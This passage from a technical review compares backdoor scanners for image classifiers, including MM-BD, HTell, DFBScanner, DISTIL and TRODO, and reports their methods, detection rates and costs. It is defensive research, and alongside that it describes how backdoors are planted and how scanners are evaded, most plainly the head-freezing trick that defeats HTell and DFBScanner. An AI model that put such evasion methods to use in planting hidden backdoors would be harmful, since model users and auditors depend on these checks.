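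*Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware* (Erichson, Taylor and Mahoney, 2020) adds random noise to images at increasing intensity, without any search, and summarises the network's responses in "titration curves". Backdoored networks were more sensitive to the noise, and their responses revealed the target class. For example, as the noise increases, a clean traffic-sign model might spread its wrong predictions over many classes, while a backdoored one increasingly predicts its target class, "speed limit".

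Random noise is an inefficient way to find a backdoor, since it hardly moves an image in any one direction. TRODO can use a much smaller perturbation because it follows the gradient. But adding noise doesn't require gradients, so a defender who can only see the model's outputs could still do it.

### The largest margin

*MM-BD* (2022) describes a scanner that starts from random images and asks how strongly the network can favour each class. For class c, it looks for the image x with the largest margin between that class's logit and the highest of the others:

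m_c = max over x of [z_c(x) − max over k ≠ c of z_k(x)]

The scanner uses gradient ascent from several random starts to move towards each class's maximum margin, then checks whether one class's margin is an outlier. If nine classes of a traffic-sign model have margins between 40 and 55 and "speed limit" has a margin of 120, the scanner flags the model. The method assumes that the network has overfitted the trigger, whatever the trigger looks like, and that only a few classes are targets. The number of source classes doesn't matter.

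TRODO measures how quickly confidence rises within a small perturbation budget, whereas MM-BD measures the largest margin each class can reach. MM-BD compares the classes of one model with each other, so it doesn't need a clean surrogate. Dividing all the logits by a constant can make TRODO miss a backdoor, but it shrinks every margin in MM-BD by the same factor, so the outlier class stands out just as much.

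The comparison between classes is also MM-BD's main weakness, because no class stands out if all of them are targets. According to the supplement to *DISTIL*, MM-BD also raises many false alarms when there are few classes, and is much less effective if the attacker adapts the training process to evade it.

Another problem is that some classes are easy to recognise even without a trigger. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) point out that the target class's margin comes from both its normal features and the trigger, while other classes' margins come only from their normal features. Suppose "stop" gets a margin of 100 from its octagon and lettering, and "speed limit", the target, gets 60 from its normal features and 50 from the trigger. The target's total of 110 hardly stands out from 100. If the scanner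 could remove 90% of the normal part, the margins would be 10 for "stop" and 56 for "speed limit".

Class subspace orthogonalisation does this with about ten clean images per class. It first learns a mask for each class that picks out the internal features the network uses to recognise it. It then repeats the search for the largest margin, but minimises

−margin(x) + λ · C(x)

where C(x) is the average similarity between the features of x and the class's normal features, with negative similarities counted as zero. For MM-BD, λ is 400. Yang and colleagues also analyse a linear classifier in which each class's weights are a combination of its training images. There, if the search avoids those images' directions completely, every score falls to zero except the target's.

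The table shows the percentage of correct scans on the same CIFAR-10 models with and without this addition. For backdoored models, a scan counts as correct only if it also identifies the right target class.

| Models | Poisoning rate | MM-BD | With clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 86 | 96 |
| Patch, all-to-one | 0.1% | 82 | 92 |
| Warping, all-to-one | 5% | 90 | 88 |
| Input-aware, all-to-one | 5% | 76 | 84 |
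| Quantisation, all-to-one | 1% | 0 | 36 |
| Patch, one source class | 0.1% | 66 | 96 |
| Patch, one source class, mixed labels | 0.1% | 40 | 70 |
| Warping, one source class | 5% | 0 | 20 |

Each figure comes from ten models, each scanned five times, so a single model can account for a ten-point difference. Yang and colleagues chose the lowest poisoning rate at which each attack still worked well. When they raised the rate to 10%, accuracy for the quantisation trigger was 66% without clean images and 88% with them.

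The mixed-label attack also puts the trigger on some correctly labelled images from other classes, as TrojAI's engineers did for their source-specific triggers. Adding these images made the backdoors harder to detect here.

An obvious way to try to evade the new method is to build the trigger from the target class's normal features. Yang and colleagues tested this by blending pieces of a dog's face into other images, with "dog" as the target. The method still detected at least 90% of the backdoors, even when the dog was clearly visible.

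Class subspace orthogonalisation and TRODO both try to remove an image's normal class features so that the backdoor's effect is easier to see. TRODO distorts the photographs, while Yang and colleagues leave them intact and work on the network's internal features. Their results show that a scan can benefit from natural images without distorting them, and that a few images are enough. With five per class, the scanner passed 92% of clean models, but with only one per class it passed 70%. Yang and colleagues did not test TRODO, so it isn't known which use of clean images works better.

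### Skipping the image

FreeEagle starts from an invented internal representation, as if the first half of the network had already processed an image. According to Yu, Fang and colleagues, it adjusts this representation to maximise each class's logit and flags any class whose logit becomes abnormally high. This saves time because the gradients pass through only the later layers. However, the representation it finds may not be one that any real image produces.

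HTell, a scanner that Yu, Yin and colleagues published in May 2026, skips the search. It probes only the network's head, usually the last layer or layers that turn internal features into logits. Yu, Yin and colleagues assume that planting a backdoor enlarges or distorts the region of feature space that the head assigns to the target class. If so, random features should land in that region unusually often.

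A scan has four steps:

1. Send 32 images of random noise through the earlier layers to find the range of the features.
2. Draw random features, from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 if the features are never negative, or usually from a bell curve if they can be.
3. Feed these directly into the head and convert the logits into probabilities.
4. Average each class's probability over all the random features and flag the model if the highest average exceeds a threshold.

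In a clean ten-class model, each average might be close to 0.1. If "speed limit" has an average of 0.5, HTell flags the model and identifies that class as the target. For one architecture, PreAct ResNet-18, the scanner uses a related statistic that gives more weight to large probabilities.

The better distribution for HTell's random features differed between ResNet-18 and EfficientNet. HTell caught 99.1% of backdoored ResNet-18 models with the uniform distribution and 81.3% with the bell curve. For EfficientNet, it caught 62.5% with the uniform distribution and 96.8% with the bell curve.

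DFBScanner, the companion scanner from Yu, Fang and colleagues, calculates up to 62 statistics for each class from the final layer's weights and biases, such as the average weight and the length of the weight vector. It combines some of these into one score per class, then compares the pattern of scores with the average pattern for clean models, treating low similarity as a sign of a backdoor.

Yu, Yin and colleagues compared HTell with several earlier scanners on 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean models. They retuned the earlier scanners' thresholds for each combination of dataset and architecture.

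| Scanner | Starting input | Backdoored models caught | Clean models flagged | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-free TrojanNet detector | Random images | 7.3% | 9.1% | 2.5 hours |
| MM-BD | Random images | 35.1% | 19.4% | 7 minutes |
| FreeEagle | Random internal features | 35.0% | 12.5% | 9 minutes |
| HTell | Random features at the head | 99.0% | 1.7% | 0.012 seconds |

The data-free TrojanNet detector flagged a larger share of clean models than of backdoored ones. The comparison somewhat understates how often the older scanners detected a backdoor, because a detection apparently counted only if the scanner also identified the correct target class. The same rule applied to HTell, however, and it missed only 14 of the 1,350 backdoored models.

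Some results for the older scanners are unreliable. The two papers give identical figures for BARBIE, another scanner that uses internal features, although their CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign test sets differ in size. The companion paper reports that Neural Cleanse caught 45.33% of backdoored models overall, but its figures for the four datasets imply about 58%. These errors are far too small to explain HTell's lead.

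DFBScanner caught 97.2% of 4,320 backdoored models and flagged 4.2% of 382 clean ones. The 0.95% false-positive rate in the abstract comes from a smaller test set. On CIFAR-10, DFBScanner caught only 66% of the backdoored models that used a small convolutional network.

Both scanners also caught all 64 backdoors planted by DFBA, the attack that edits a trained network instead of poisoning its data, while MM-BD caught only two.

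All-to-all attacks don't produce a single outlying class, so to detect them HTell compares a model's whole pattern of averages with that of clean models. This variant caught 693 of 700 all-to-all backdoors and wrongly flagged 8 of 210 clean models. DFBScanner caught all 120 such backdoors it was tested on.

Yu and colleagues call HTell and DFBScanner data-free because they need no images, but both scanners need reference models, including backdoored ones, to set their thresholds. Yu, Yin and colleagues trained 85 clean and 485 backdoored models for HTell, and DFBScanner used 160 clean and 864 backdoored models. TRODO normally needs one clean surrogate model for each architecture. A defender with a large repository may not need reference models if they can compare the repository's models with each other. DFBScanner caught 104 of 108 backdoored models in a test of this approach.

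The detection rates may also depend on how closely the reference models match the suspects. Both papers mainly use BackdoorBench's default settings, and neither reports results for adversarially trained classifiers, on which TRODO works well. DFBScanner does generalise to new triggers, though. When the reference models covered only half of the attacks, its detection rate fell by no more than two percentage points on any dataset.

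An attacker who knows about HTell can easily defeat it by training a clean network, freezing the head and then planting the backdoor in the earlier layers. HTell caught only 10.7% of such models on CIFAR-10 and 5.0% on traffic signs, and the attack lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. Probing one block earlier raised the detection rates to 92.1% and 89.3%, but Yu, Yin and colleagues don't report false positives for this version, and an attacker could freeze that block too. Freezing the final layer also defeats DFBScanner. TRODO measures the response of the whole network, so freezing the head wouldn't necessarily hide a backdoor from it.

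### Candidate triggers from an image generator

DISTIL turns noise into a picture using a diffusion model, an image generator that removes noise in many small steps. The suspect classifier guides each step towards a picture that it strongly associates with a suspected target class. If the classifier has a backdoor, this picture should contain something similar to the trigger.

For each pair of a source and a target class, *DISTIL* changes the generator's next step to

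μ̃ = μ + Σ · ∇ log[f(target | x) / f(source | x)] + λ₁ · η

Here x is the current noisy picture, μ is the next picture the generator would normally predict, and Σ describes how much that picture can vary. The gradient points towards pictures that the classifier is more likely to assign to the target class and less likely to assign to the source class. The last term, η, is random noise, and λ₁ controls its strength.

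The extra noise makes adversarial patterns less likely. Such a pattern may depend on exact pixel values, so a little noise can spoil it before the next step, while a real trigger should survive. In the pseudocode, the noise weakens as the picture nears completion.

After 50 steps, the scanner keeps the picture δ as a candidate trigger if the classifier gives it a target-class probability of at least 0.95. Otherwise it tries again, up to five times. It then adds the candidate to other images x′ of the source class and measures how well the effect transfers:

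score = average of [p(target | x′ + δ) − p(source | x′ + δ)]

Suppose the source is "stop" and the target is "speed limit". If a clean model gives the altered stop signs an average probability of 0.10 for "speed limit" and 0.85 for "stop", the score is 0.10 − 0.85 = −0.75. If a backdoored model gives them 0.92 and 0.05, the score is 0.92 − 0.05 = 0.87. The highest score for any pair of classes determines whether the scanner flags the model.

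DISTIL generates its candidates without data, but it needs clean images of the source classes to score them. The "data-free" in its title therefore applies only to generating the candidates, and TRODO-Zero needs less information about the training distribution than DISTIL does.

On the BackdoorBench models, DISTIL's accuracy averaged 90.4% on CIFAR-10, 88.7% on traffic signs and 86.2% on Tiny ImageNet. The best of the eleven other scanners, BTI-DBF, reached 82.2%, 82.8% and 79.0%. DISTIL beat TRODO in 30 of the 33 combinations of dataset and attack. This is good evidence that a scan can do better without distorted photographs, although the same group developed DISTIL and TRODO. In a separate all-to-all test that included no other scanners, DISTIL's accuracy ranged from 81.3% to 90.8%, depending on the attack.

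The TrojAI results are less clear. This table gives DISTIL's percentage accuracy with tuned settings, with fixed settings, and in a faster version that searches fewer pairs of classes. The times are averages per model, in hours.

| Round | Tuned | Fixed | Fast | Time, tuned | Time, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.1 | 80.6 | 78.0 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 82.9 | 76.4 | 79.1 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 79.5 | 72.8 | 73.9 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
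| 3 | 78.4 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 84.6 | 78.0 | 82.3 | 2.1 | 0.07 |
| 11 | 80.4 | 73.3 | 75.6 | 14.4 | 0.2 |

The tuned version of DISTIL is less accurate than TRODO in rounds 0 and 1, at most 1.8 points more accurate in rounds 2 to 4, and 19 points more accurate in round 11. The tuning used models from TrojAI's training rounds. With fixed settings, DISTIL is less accurate than TRODO in every round except round 11.

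However, the supplement to *DISTIL* repeats the tuned results but labels them as AUCs instead of accuracies. If they are AUCs, comparing them with TRODO's accuracies is wrong.

The full search takes a lot of computation because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of classes. A model with 130 classes has 16,770 ordered pairs. The fast version pairs each target with only the source class least similar to it according to the network, which leaves 130 searches. In the main paper's results, the fast version loses 2.3 to 5.6 points of accuracy, although the paper says it doesn't sacrifice accuracy.

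In another experiment, the researchers gave the scanner clean images and had it search for triggers either with the image generator or by changing pixels directly. Accuracy was 81.8% to 86.0% with the generator and 57.4% to 74.5% without it. Removing the extra noise lowered accuracy by only 1.2 to 4.0 points. The generator has learned what natural pictures look like, so using it rules out many patterns that would also fool a clean network. Although DISTIL doesn't start from natural images, it relies heavily on a model trained on about 64 million pictures.

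The supplement criticises TRODO for depending on the quality and diversity of its OOD samples, but DISTIL has a similar dependence. Its accuracy fell by 3.3 to 8.7 points when it used a generator trained on LSUN, another image collection.

A candidate trigger can also help repair a model after the scan. The researchers added candidate triggers to clean images and retrained ten backdoored CIFAR-10 models on these images with their correct labels. The average attack success rate fell to 8.6%. TRODO only labels a model as clean or backdoored, so a defender who wants to repair it has to find the trigger or target class some other way.

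### What each scanner needs

The times in this table come from different models and hardware, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Scanner | Images and reference models | Access to the suspect model | Label mappings | Time per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRODO | Clean training images, a clean surrogate | Gradients | All-to-one, all-to-all | 2 to 16 minutes |
| TRODO-Zero | Images from another dataset, a clean surrogate | Gradients | All-to-one, all-to-all | Same procedure as TRODO |
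| Data-free TrojanNet detector | None | Gradients | One target class | 2.5 hours |
| Noise-response analysis | Images to add noise to | Outputs | One target class | Short, as no search is needed |
| MM-BD | None | Gradients | One target class, any number of source classes | 7 minutes |
| MM-BD with class subspace orthogonalisation | About ten clean images per class | Gradients and internal features | One target class, any number of source classes | Slightly longer than MM-BD |
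| FreeEagle | None | Gradients in the later layers | One target class | 9 minutes |
| DISTIL | Clean images for scoring, a pretrained image generator | Gradients | One-to-one, all-to-one, all-to-all | 4 minutes to 14 hours |
| HTell | Clean and backdoored reference models | Separate access to the head | All-to-one, all-to-all with a variant | 0.013 seconds |
| DFBScanner | Clean and backdoored reference models | Final-layer weights | All-to-one, all-to-all | 0.001 seconds |
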